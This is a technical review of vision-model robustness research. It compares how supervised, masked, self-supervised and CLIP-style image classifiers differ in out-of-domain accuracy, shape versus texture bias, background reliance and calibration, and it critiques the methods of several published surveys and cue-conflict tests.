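$$\text{OOD} = \left(\prod_{d=1}^{5}\frac{\text{acc}_d}{\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}}\right)^{1/5}$$

The five sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, photographs repainted in another style, edge drawings and silhouettes. The score mainly measures robustness to renditions, because none of the sets consists of ordinary photographs from a new source, such as those in ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that this robustness depends heavily on whether the training images include renditions. The score can exceed 1 because the test sets differ in difficulty. ImageNet-R, for example, covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes.

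Object focus uses images in which the object has a new background. In one version the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random class:

$$\text{object focus} = 1 - (\text{acc}_{\text{same-class background}} - \text{acc}_{\text{random background}})$$

A classifier that gets 90% right with matching backgrounds and 83% with random ones has an object focus of 0.93. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this test.

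Three of the survey's comparisons concern pretraining directly. Each cell gives the average of the first group, then that of the second:

| Comparison | Out-of-domain score | Shape bias | Object focus | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers on ImageNet-1K, then ImageNet-21K (16 each) | 0.61, 0.69 (p < 0.1) | 0.39, 0.42 (p ≥ 0.2) | 0.94, 0.95 (p ≥ 0.2) | 0.0046, 0.0027 (p < 0.05) |
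| Supervised, then self-supervised and fine-tuned (25 each) | 0.58, 0.73 (p < 0.05) | 0.38, 0.39 (p < 0.2) | 0.93, 0.95 (p < 0.05) | 0.0034, 0.0045 (p ≥ 0.2) |
| Supervised, then zero-shot vision-language (24 each) | 0.56, 1.00 (p < 0.05) | 0.35, 0.56 (p < 0.05) | 0.93, 0.93 (p ≥ 0.2) | 0.0044, 0.0337 (p < 0.05) |

"Self-supervised" here covers masked image modelling, self-distillation and other methods that train without labels. "Vision-language" means CLIP and similar models.

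At the usual threshold of 0.05, the larger dataset has no statistically significant effect on transformers' out-of-domain score, and only the vision-language models differ significantly in shape bias. When several networks share a design, Hesse and colleagues enter the same supervised counterpart several times, so the groups contain fewer distinct supervised networks than their sizes suggest. If the t-tests count these copies as separate observations, the p-values are too low.

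The average for convolutional networks also hides large differences between models. Their average out-of-domain score is 0.60 for both datasets, but 3 of the 14 pairs, all versions of EfficientNetV2, fell from between 0.32 and 0.64 to between 0.13 and 0.16 with ImageNet-21K. The average for the other 11 pairs rose from 0.63 to 0.73, a gain at least as large as the transformers'.

The geometric mean may contribute to such collapses, because failure on one kind of image can make the whole score very low. A network with a relative accuracy of 0.80 on four sets and 0.01 on the fifth scores only 0.33, although its ordinary average is 0.64.

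### How much comes from masking

The self-supervised group leads the supervised group by 0.15 on the out-of-domain score, but the loss alone does not explain the gap. Many of the self-supervised models were pretrained on more images, and Hesse and colleagues name the larger datasets as a probable reason for the improvement. DINOv2, for instance, was pretrained on 142 million images, while most of the supervised counterparts were pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

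Their list of individual scores allows a closer comparison. In the following pairs, the first network learned from ImageNet-1K labels alone, and the second had masked pretraining on the same images before fine-tuning:

| Pair | Out-of-domain score | Shape bias | Object focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, then MAE | 0.56, 0.58 | 0.40, 0.36 | 0.93, 0.95 |
| MViTv2-B, then Hiera-B | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.33, 0.34 | 0.95, 0.94 |
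| ConvNeXt-B, then ConvNeXt V2-B | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.42 | 0.95, 0.96 |

MViTv2 and Hiera are transformers that reduce the resolution from layer to layer, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. Hiera and ConvNeXt V2 differ somewhat from their supervised counterparts, so only the first pair shares an architecture.

In pairs of models trained on the same images, the masked model's out-of-domain score is only 0.02 to 0.04 higher. Its shape bias is lower in one pair, almost the same in another and 0.12 higher in the third. Three pairs are too few for a firm estimate, but they provide no evidence that masking alone produces the group's lead of 0.15 or consistently affects shape bias.

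The training recipe can make a larger difference than masking. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K with DeiT III, an improved recipe for supervised vision transformers, has an out-of-domain score of 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary supervised ViT-B/16, which uses the same photographs and also trains on labels. If the survey had compared MAE with DeiT III instead of the ordinary ViT-B/16, masking would appear to reduce the out-of-domain score by 0.12.

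DeiT III also allows a better comparison of datasets, because the survey includes the same four network sizes for both ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K. Averaged over the four, the out-of-domain score rises from 0.68 to 0.76 with ImageNet-21K, while shape bias falls slightly, from 0.42 to 0.41. For four sizes of ConvNeXt, the out-of-domain score rises from 0.65 to 0.78 and shape bias from 0.28 to 0.33. More labelled images of more classes therefore seem to help with renditions even when they hardly change shape bias. The two datasets still differ in number of images, variety and labels, and the survey doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

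### EVA-02 and the overall ranking

Hesse and colleagues combine their nine measures into one score. For each measure, they calculate how many standard deviations a model lies above or below the average, and then take a weighted mean. The base-sized EVA-02 comes first, with an accuracy of 88%, an out-of-domain score of 0.86 and an object focus of 0.97.

The survey lists EVA-02 as a self-supervised model trained on ImageNet-21K. It doesn't mention that EVA-02 was trained to predict the features of EVA-CLIP, so a reader could credit ImageNet-21K or masking for properties that may come from CLIP. EVA-02's result is also not unusual for a CLIP-related network, since OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 0.82 after fine-tuning and the version trained on LAION-2B scores 0.87.

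EVA-02 also appears among the transformers trained on ImageNet-21K in the survey's comparison of datasets. Some of the rise from 0.61 to 0.69 may therefore come from a different loss and a CLIP teacher rather than from the additional images.

A model's rank is a poor guide to its features. The large version of SigLIP 2, a vision-language model that Google released in 2025, has the highest raw accuracy on the five shifted sets but ranks last of all 326 models. The main reasons are its size (882 million parameters, about 19 standard deviations above the average) and its calibration error (about 13 standard deviations above). Its object focus of 0.98 and shape bias of 0.69 are more informative about its features. The survey does not include DINOv3 or Perception Encoder, two other large image encoders from 2025.

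### Zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models

The largest gap in the survey, between 0.56 for supervised networks and 1.00 for vision-language models, also changes how the classifier is made. The supervised networks trained on ImageNet labels, while most of the vision-language models classified zero-shot. Some released CLIP models exist in both forms:

| Base-sized network | Pretraining | Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Out-of-domain score | Shape bias |
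|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | zero-shot | 68% | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | fine-tuned | 85% | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | zero-shot | 70% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | fine-tuned | 85% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| ConvNeXt-B | labels, ImageNet-21K | fine-tuned | 86% | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 142 million images, no captions | fine-tuned | 85% | 0.79 | 0.49 |

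After fine-tuning, OpenAI's CLIP has the same out-of-domain score as a supervised ConvNeXt and about the same shape bias. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, has the highest shape bias of the four fine-tuned networks. Image-text models appear far more robust than label-trained ones in the zero-shot results, but not after fine-tuning.

Part of the fall in relative score after fine-tuning comes from dividing by ImageNet accuracy. Multiplying each score by that accuracy gives the geometric mean of the raw accuracies on the shifted sets, which drops from about 75% to 70% for OpenAI's CLIP and from about 76% to 74% for the LAION-2B version. The fine-tuned LAION-2B model thus recognizes renditions nearly as well as before, but its relative score falls by a fifth because it has become much better on ordinary photographs.

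Hesse and colleagues compare raw accuracies to check whether dataset size explains the advantage of vision-language models. Of the 15 models with the highest accuracy on the shifted sets, 14 are vision-language models, the best of which scores 87%. The other, a DINOv2 network, scores 79%. They infer that something besides the amount of data helps, probably the language part.

The evidence for that inference is weak because DINOv2 was trained on fewer images than the vision-language models (142 million, compared with 400 million to several billion pairs), and its images were selected by a different process. The choice of images also matters among models with the same loss. Of the CLIP-style models with a ViT-L/14 encoder, the one trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs scores 85%, and the one trained on LAION-2B, with about five times as many pairs, scores 80%. This 5-point difference is more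 than half the gap between DINOv2 and the best model.

Every vision-language model in the survey learned from at least 400 million web images with text, and every purely supervised model learned from ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K. No model was trained on web images with ImageNet-style labels or on ImageNet images with captions, so comparing the models cannot separate the effect of web images from that of captions or the contrastive loss. Correcting statistically for dataset size or adding more models of the same kinds would not solve this problem. Fang and colleagues had to train new networks on ImageNet-Captions to fill one of the missing combinations.

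Some semi-supervised networks, which train on labelled and unlabelled images together, show that large gains in out-of-domain score and shape bias are possible without captions. Eight sizes of EfficientNet, a convolutional network, exist both as ordinary ImageNet-1K classifiers and in versions that also trained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images. The additional images raised the average out-of-domain score from 0.62 to 0.77 and the average shape bias from 0.24 to 0.30. For the largest size, the out-of-domain score rose from 0.57 to 0.86 and shape bias from 0.26 to 0.44. Semi-supervised training does not always bring such gains, however. Six semi-supervised ResNets and ResNeXts, trained on other web images, had out-of-domain scores of only 0.24 to 0.44, below those of their supervised counterparts.

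*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum et al., 2023), which covers classification and several other vision tasks, has the same problem. Supervised networks performed best, but the winners were pretrained on more data than many of the self-supervised networks they beat, so the result does not show that labels are the better training signal.

The vision-language models' calibration error is, on average, almost eight times that of their supervised counterparts, but the cause of this difference is also uncertain. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 has an error of 0.011, while the LAION-2B model of the same design has an error of 0.037. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, likewise found that calibration varied with the source and number of training pairs.

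Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidences by dividing all its scores by one constant chosen on held-out images. After this correction, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including on shifted images. The constant changes the confidence but never the predicted class, so poor calibration before the correction does not indicate poor features.

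### Backgrounds and attention maps

Linear-probed self-supervised networks had an average object focus of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for their supervised counterparts. They lost about 12 points of accuracy when the background came from a random class, while the supervised networks lost about 7. Hesse and colleagues find this notable because Caron and colleagues had reported that DINO's attention maps follow the outlines of objects. Hesse and colleagues suggest that attention maps may not reliably explain a classifier's decisions.

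The difference reaches only p < 0.1, and the individual scores point to a narrower explanation. The group has 13 networks:

- Eight transformers trained with DINO or DINOv2 have an average object focus of 0.93, the same as the supervised group.
- MAE has 0.85, and three sizes of Hiera, which also uses masked pretraining, have 0.78, 0.79 and 0.85.
- A ResNet-50 trained with DINO has 0.69.

The networks whose attention maps look object-centred depend on backgrounds about as much as supervised networks do, so other networks lowered the average. This still supports a weaker version of the warning, because these transformers should have scored higher than the supervised ones if a clean attention map meant that the classifier ignored the background.

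The low scores of MAE and Hiera could result from their low accuracy or from masked pretraining encoding backgrounds strongly, as the theory of pixel variance predicts. Across all 326 models, accuracy and object focus have a rank correlation of 0.72. The smallest Hiera reaches 57% on ImageNet with a linear probe and has an object focus of 0.78. AlexNet, a supervised network from 2012, has the same accuracy and an object focus of 0.80. At equal accuracy, there is no clear sign that masked networks depend unusually on backgrounds.

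The ResNet-50 is harder to explain, because an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 with similar accuracy (76%, compared with 75%) has an object focus of 0.93. Its accuracy on corrupted images is also close to zero, so the checkpoint or the way it was tested may be responsible.

Fine-tuning removes most of these differences. MAE's object focus rises to 0.95, the three Hiera networks reach 0.93 to 0.94, and the ResNet-50 reaches 0.92. On this test, the fine-tuned classifiers show little of the linear probes' sensitivity to backgrounds.

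### Which visual changes cause mistakes

ImageNet-X is a set of annotations for ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs. Annotators marked how an image stands out, for example because of an unusual pose or texture, or because another object blocks the view. These annotations help researchers identify what makes an image difficult, which they can't learn from average robustness scores.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, used these annotations to compare four networks:

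| Network | Pretraining | Classifier | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | labels, ImageNet-21K | fine-tuned | 85.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | labels, ImageNet-21K | fine-tuned | 85.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, LAION-400M | zero-shot | 67.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP, LAION-400M | zero-shot | 66.3% |

The paper describes the networks as similar in accuracy. The two architectures are similar within each kind of pretraining, but the supervised and CLIP networks are more than 18 points apart.

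For each factor, Vishniakov and colleagues divided the error rate on images marked with that factor by the error rate on all images. CLIP models had lower ratios than supervised ones, particularly for unusual shapes, textures and subcategories, and for blocked objects and dark images. All four networks had their highest ratio for texture.

The ratio makes networks with high overall error rates look more robust, because it divides by that rate. Suppose the supervised ViT misclassifies 40% of the images with unusual textures and the CLIP ViT misclassifies 60%. Their overall error rates are 14.5% and 33%, so their ratios would be 2.8 and 1.8. CLIP would appear more robust to texture even though it misclassified 1.5 times as many of these images.

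Tu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by fitting a line that relates accuracy on a factor to overall accuracy, as Taori and colleagues did for shifted test sets. They compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 fine-tuned ones with 127 ImageNet models without image-text pretraining. Zero-shot CLIP models lay above the line for 6 of 10 factors: subcategory, shape, texture, colour, and objects that are smaller or larger than usual. They lay below it for pose and partial views, and followed the same trend as other models for backgrounds.

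Both surveys find that CLIP has an advantage on unusual shapes, textures and subcategories, so these results are more credible than either survey's results for the other factors. CLIP shows no advantage on unusual backgrounds, although the theory of Xue and colleagues predicts that detailed captions protect against misleading backgrounds. This doesn't settle whether the theory is right, because an unusual background isn't necessarily associated with a wrong class.

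The source of the training pairs also mattered. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's collection, but less robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion LAION pairs all followed this trend, so the pattern of mistakes changed with the source of the pairs but not with their number. This is one of the few survey comparisons that isolate an effect of the data, since all the models use the same loss, though some training settings still differ between the two sources.

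Vishniakov and colleagues found that supervised networks had higher raw accuracy than CLIP on most shifted versions of ImageNet, but CLIP had higher accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They think the supervised networks benefited from fine-tuning on the same 1,000 classes that the tests use.

They left out masked and other self-supervised networks because these behaved much like supervised ones in preliminary tests. They suggest that the final supervised fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K could explain the similarity. The small differences between supervised and masked networks on the same images in Hesse's survey agree with this. Because they left these networks out, their paper has no measurements to test the explanation.

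### Shape bias across the surveys

In all three surveys, zero-shot CLIP models classify by shape more often than supervised networks do. In the comparison by Vishniakov and colleagues, the CLIP model's shape bias was 7 points higher than the supervised model's for one architecture and 12 points higher for the other. Even the CLIP ViT, which had the highest shape bias of the four networks, classified by texture more often than by shape, following shape in only 46.4% of its decisions.

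Tu and colleagues found the highest shape bias in zero-shot CLIP models, including those with convolutional image encoders. Model size did not explain the high shape bias, because the smaller of two models trained on the same 80 million LAION pairs had more of it. The ViT-B/32 had a shape bias of 0.63 and the larger ViT-L/14 had 0.54, though the ViT-B/32 also uses coarser patches.

The surveys offer different explanations for CLIP's behaviour. Tu and colleagues speculate that learning to match images with text causes its shape bias. Vishniakov and colleagues think more diverse training data is the likely reason for its lower error ratios, and ask whether still more data would raise its shape bias. Both explanations fit the released models equally well, because the released CLIP models were trained with both the image-text loss and the more diverse data.

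After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP's shape bias fell to about the level of other networks with large pretraining datasets. How far it fell depended on a setting that surveys rarely control, the resolution of the images during fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of CLIP models, each fine-tuned at 224 pixels and at a higher resolution. These are four of the pairs:

| Fine-tuned CLIP model | Shape bias at 224 pixels | Shape bias at higher resolution |
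|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, LAION | 0.51 | 0.42 (336 pixels) |
| ViT-B/32, LAION | 0.45 | 0.33 (384 pixels) |
| ConvNeXt-B, LAION | 0.38 | 0.31 (384 pixels) |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's pairs | 0.45 | 0.39 (336 pixels) |

In all seven pairs, the higher resolution lowered shape bias by 6 to 12 points, while ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to two points. Higher resolution preserves more fine detail, which may make texture easier to use. This drop is much larger than the one-point difference in shape bias between supervised and fine-tuned self-supervised networks in Hesse's survey. Someone who compares two fine-tuned checkpoints without considering resolution could therefore mistake an effect of fine-tuning for an effect of pretraining.

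## Tests that alter shape, texture and background

A photograph contains many cues at once, so a correct answer doesn't show which ones the classifier used. Researchers therefore weaken one cue, or combine cues from different classes, and record how the classifier's answers change.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) introduced the most widely used test of this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, where "CNNs" are convolutional networks. They used style transfer, in which a neural network repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to produce pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. The test has 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 images that supply shapes and 48 that supply textures. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

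$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People mostly answered with the shape, and ImageNet-trained convolutional networks mostly answered with the texture.

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 such images, and 350 of its answers follow shape, 150 follow texture and 500 follow neither. Its shape bias is 350/(350 + 150), or 70%, though only 35% of its answers follow shape. A much worse classifier, with 35 answers for shape, 15 for texture and 950 for neither, has the same shape bias.

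Answers that match neither cue are common. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30%, on average. The standard procedure raises both figures by considering only the classes in the test. If a network's first guess is "violin" and its second is "cat", but only "cat" is a test class, the answer counts as "cat". With all classes allowed, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

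The images are also hard to interpret. In a test by Kim and colleagues, people asked to name both cues got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time, so a person who ignores the texture may not have recognized it.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three more objections. The transferred texture often includes colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may depend on those instead. Style transfer also covers the whole picture, including the background, which gives the texture more area than the shape. Finally, the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

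### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoid the contest between cues. They weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. For their main experiment they used 800 photographs, 50 for each of the 16 classes, and four alterations:

- Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts global shape, such as the outline of an animal.
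- Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as an ear or a wheel.
- A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges weakens texture.
- Conversion to greyscale removes colour.

Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| Classifier | Training | Global shape altered | Local shape altered | Texture altered | Colour removed |
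|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | labels | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | labels | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | labels | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | masked images, then fine-tuning | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT-B/16 | labels, ImageNet-21K | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT-B | labels, ImageNet-1K | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
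| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | image-text pairs | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Breaking up local shapes in the images reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing their textures did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

CLIP's results are closest to people's, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to its training with language. But its lead over DeiT-B, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K labels, is 3 points for local shape and 2 for texture. A better training recipe raised the ResNet-50's result for local shape by 34 points without pretraining. The masked ConvNeXt V2 is at most 4 points ahead of the supervised ConvNeXt, and the two also differ in design and training images. The CLIP row is also somewhat uncertain, because Burgert and colleagues list the model's zero-shot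 ImageNet accuracy as about 78%, while Hesse's survey gives 68% for a zero-shot CLIP of the same size.

Their measurements also show that the alterations differ in strength. The smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, so a network that relied equally on both cues would lose more from the shuffle. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. When Burgert and colleagues drew the lines of an 8-by-8 grid over intact photographs, the basic ResNet-50 kept only 54% of its accuracy, and ConvNeXt V2 kept 91%. Shuffling reduced them to 7% and 35%, so the grid lines explain only part of the loss.

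Further tests by Burgert and colleagues also support the main conclusion. When they suppressed two cues at once, ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s did better with only shape left than with only texture left. Their result is strong evidence that these networks need local shape on ordinary photographs, but weaker evidence that they need it more than texture, because the comparison depends on how thoroughly each alteration removes its cue.

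### Separating an image into shape and texture

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) test each cue by itself. To make the shape version of an image, they use edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. After thousands of steps, surfaces become smooth while the main outlines remain. To make the texture version, they divide the image into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a randomly chosen piece of the same image.

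Let $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ be a network's accuracies on the shape and texture versions, and $s$ and $t$ the averages of these accuracies over all 43 networks in the study. The shape bias is then

$$S = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s+Q_T/t}$$

A value above 0.5 means that a network does better on shape, relative to texture, than the collection does on average. It doesn't mean that shape decides more than half of its answers, and the value would change if other networks joined the collection. Some of the results are:

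| Network | Classifier | Shape version | Texture version | Shape bias $S$ | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | trained on ImageNet labels | 32.6% | 84.8% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | zero-shot | 60.5% | 77.6% | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | trained on ImageNet labels | 69.9% | 93.1% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | zero-shot | 79.9% | 75.8% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| BEiT | masked, then trained on labels | 78.2% | 97.4% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
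| EVA-02-L | masked, then trained on labels | 92.1% | 98.8% | 0.58 | 0.54 |

BEiT recognizes nearly as many shape versions as the CLIP ViT, so CLIP's higher shape bias comes almost entirely from its lower accuracy on texture versions. EVA-02 is more accurate than CLIP on both versions but has a lower shape bias. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network uses shape more. The table can't show which loss is better for learning shape, because the networks also differ in size, training images and type of classifier.

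The two ResNet-101s are more closely matched. CLIP's version is 28 points better on shape and 7 points worse on texture, so here its higher shape bias does reflect better use of shape. The cause could be the captions, the web images or the zero-shot classifier.

The ordinary ResNet-101 does much better with texture than with shape, which seems to contradict Burgert and colleagues. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the smoothing, which is much stronger in Heinert's test. The shuffled pieces are about the same size in both tests (32 cells and 36 squares), so their size can't explain it, but the scoring differs. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right broad class received more than half of the total probability. Heinert's networks, even the old VGG-19, had near-perfect accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests that they only had to choose among the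 16 classes. A claim that a network relies on texture or shape is therefore incomplete unless it states how the images were altered and how answers were scored.

Researchers often measure shape bias in the hope that it predicts robustness. Heinert's team tested this by running the networks on images with changes in contrast, blur and noise. Cue-conflict shape bias had a rank correlation of 0.79 with robustness to these corruptions. The average of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$, divided by accuracy on the originals, had a correlation of 0.95. Networks that could use either cue alone were the most robust, whichever cue they preferred. CLIP's ResNet-101 had a higher shape bias than the ordinary ResNet-101 but lower average robustness, 0.63 compared with 0.67.

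### A rebuilt test

Kim and colleagues rebuilt the cue-conflict test to measure a model's use of shape and texture separately from its preference between them. They chose ten classes that people recognize by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognize by texture, such as strawberries, and collected 300 images of each. For shape, they cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours as white lines on black. For texture, they rearranged patches taken from inside the object. People named 99% of the new shapes and 87% of the new textures.

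The score uses the rank $r_i$ of the correct class among all of the network's possible answers:

$$\text{shape score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct first guess counts as 1, a correct second guess as 1/2 and a correct hundredth guess as 1/100. The texture score works in the same way, and the shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the two. These are results for ResNet-50s with different training:

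| Training | Shape score | Texture score | Shape preference | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labels | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| SimCLR v2 (contrastive, images only) | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive, images only) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| DINO (self-distillation) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| labels, with strong malicious pixel changes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.74 |

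The last network, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to pixels, has by far the strongest shape bias on the cue-conflict test but recognizes shapes worst of the five. DINO has the lowest cue-conflict shape bias but the highest shape score. The two contrastive methods favor shape mainly because they recognize texture less well than the supervised network. DINO is clearly better than the supervised network at shape and only slightly worse at texture.

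Kim and colleagues also tested linear probes on three OpenCLIP models, which are CLIP-style networks trained on LAION-2B, and on three DINOv2 models. All six were significantly biased toward shape in the new test. In the cue-conflict test, all three DINOv2 models were, but only one OpenCLIP model was. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so captions are not necessary for a shape bias.

The new test also has weaknesses. Its shapes and textures come from different classes, so the preference partly reflects how difficult the chosen classes are. Most of the expected differences between training methods disappeared when the classes had less distinctive shapes and textures. The shape images are line drawings, which may favour networks pretrained on images that included sketches. Kim and colleagues justify the test largely by showing that its results match what they expected of each training method,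 so it is less useful as independent evidence for those expectations.

### Which claims about pretraining survive

The best-supported claim is that zero-shot CLIP models use shape better than the older supervised convolutional networks. Suppression tests and decomposition tests both support this, and neither relies on images with conflicting cues. Image-text training may not be the cause, because DINOv2 also prefers shape, supervised transformers come close to CLIP in the suppression tests, and BEiT and EVA-02 recognize shape versions of images at least as well as CLIP.

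Training with labels does not inevitably lead to texture bias, since a better training recipe changed the supervised ResNet-50 so much. Small differences in cue-conflict shape bias, such as those between masked and supervised networks in Hesse's survey, do not establish that one network uses shape more than the other. Kim and colleagues tested no MAE or BEiT model, and the masked networks in the other two studies also differ from their supervised counterparts in training images or architecture. The effect of masking on shape use is therefore still unclear.

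The drop in CLIP's shape bias after fine-tuning is also ambiguous. CLIP may have become worse at recognizing shape, or it may have kept that ability and become better at using texture. Either change would lower the ratio, so telling them apart requires separate shape and texture scores from before and after fine-tuning.

Texture bias also depends on how long a network trains. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from random weights to its 65th pass through the data. At each stage, they compared every cue-conflict image with two sentences, one naming its shape class and the other its texture class. Texture bias was strong early in training and then declined, while zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 kept rising. Sensitivity to noise also declined.

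Because the classifier could choose only between two sentences, an image it did not recognize still counted for shape or texture. The study includes no supervised or masked network for comparison, so the decline may result from longer training in general rather than from captions. In either case, two CLIP models trained on the same images with the same loss can differ in shape bias because one trained longer.

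### Separating an object from its surroundings

A network could also use shape to tell an object from its background before it identifies the object. Psychologists call this figure-ground organization. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines it in 25 networks, whose training methods include supervised learning, image-text training, masked image modelling and self-distillation.

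The researchers froze each network and trained a linear probe to decide, from the representation of one patch, whether the patch belonged to the object or the background. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs and then tested them on altered images without further training. In one test, they kept the object's outline but filled the object and the background with random textures or plain colours. In another, they placed a random shape on a surrounding background, and in a third, they used a curve to divide the image into a convex and a concave region. People tend to see surrounded and convex regions as objects.

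Averaging the accuracies of the individual networks gives:

| Pretraining group | Networks | Photographs | Random textures and colours | Surrounded shape | Convex region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6 | 97% | 91% | 87% | 60% |
| Image-text | 6 | 97% | 96% | 95% | 66% |
| Masked | 8 | 98% | 96% | 95% | 66% |
| Self-distillation | 5 | 97% | 95% | 95% | 65% |
| Guess from position alone | – | 80% | 80% | 72% | 53% |

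The supervised networks performed significantly worse than the masked and image-text networks with random textures and with convex regions. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another on any of the altered images. The supervised networks had most trouble with plain colours and less with new textures, so reliance on texture alone doesn't explain their lower average.

High accuracy with random textures is not, by itself, convincing evidence that the networks represent shape, because a simple rule based on the area of each region reached 94%. Surrounded shapes give better evidence, since the same rule reached only 66% on them while most of the probes were above 90%.

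The groups also differ in whether their networks had already learned from labels:

- The supervised AugReg and DeiT III networks had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. The third supervised design, FlexiViT, was trained on ImageNet-1K.
- In the masked group, the BEiT-3 networks had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, and the BEiT networks had been trained on ImageNet-21K labels.
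- The MAE and EVA-02 networks had not been fine-tuned on labels, nor had the image-text and self-distilled networks.

MAE is the cleanest example of masked image modelling, because EVA-02 learned from CLIP features. The two MAE networks reached 95% and 96% with random textures, and 93% and 95% on surrounded shapes. Reconstructing pixels on ImageNet-1K is evidently enough for a network to learn to separate objects from backgrounds by shape, without labels, captions or web images. Training with labels does not necessarily destroy this ability. The large BEiT-3, which had been fine-tuned, was the best of all 25 networks with random textures, at 99%, and the two DeiT III networks reached about 94% to 95%.

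These probes show what information the patches contain, but not how an ImageNet classifier uses it. A classifier could separate a cow from the grass and still use both to predict "cow". To test whether it uses the grass, researchers have to change the background and check the classifier's prediction.

### Changing the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The object focus score in Hesse's survey is based on their comparison of same-class and random-class backgrounds.

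The comparison uses a same-class background instead of the original photograph because cutting and pasting leaves visible traces. Both versions have these traces, so their effects largely cancel out. The remaining difference reflects the combined effect of losing a helpful background and gaining a misleading one.

Xiao and colleagues found that networks could often identify the class from the background alone. When each object was placed on its most misleading background, a network could misclassify up to 88% of the images. More accurate networks depended less on backgrounds, as in Hesse's survey. The backgrounds come from ImageNet, so the test covers only object-background associations that are common in that dataset. A CLIP model may have learned other associations from the web.

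In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for associations that CLIP models make between animals and backgrounds. Their test set, CounterAnimal, contains real photographs of animals, grouped by background. For each animal, they kept one group with a common background and one with an unusual background on which a CLIP model did much worse. Polar bears, for example, appear on snow in one group and on grass in the other.

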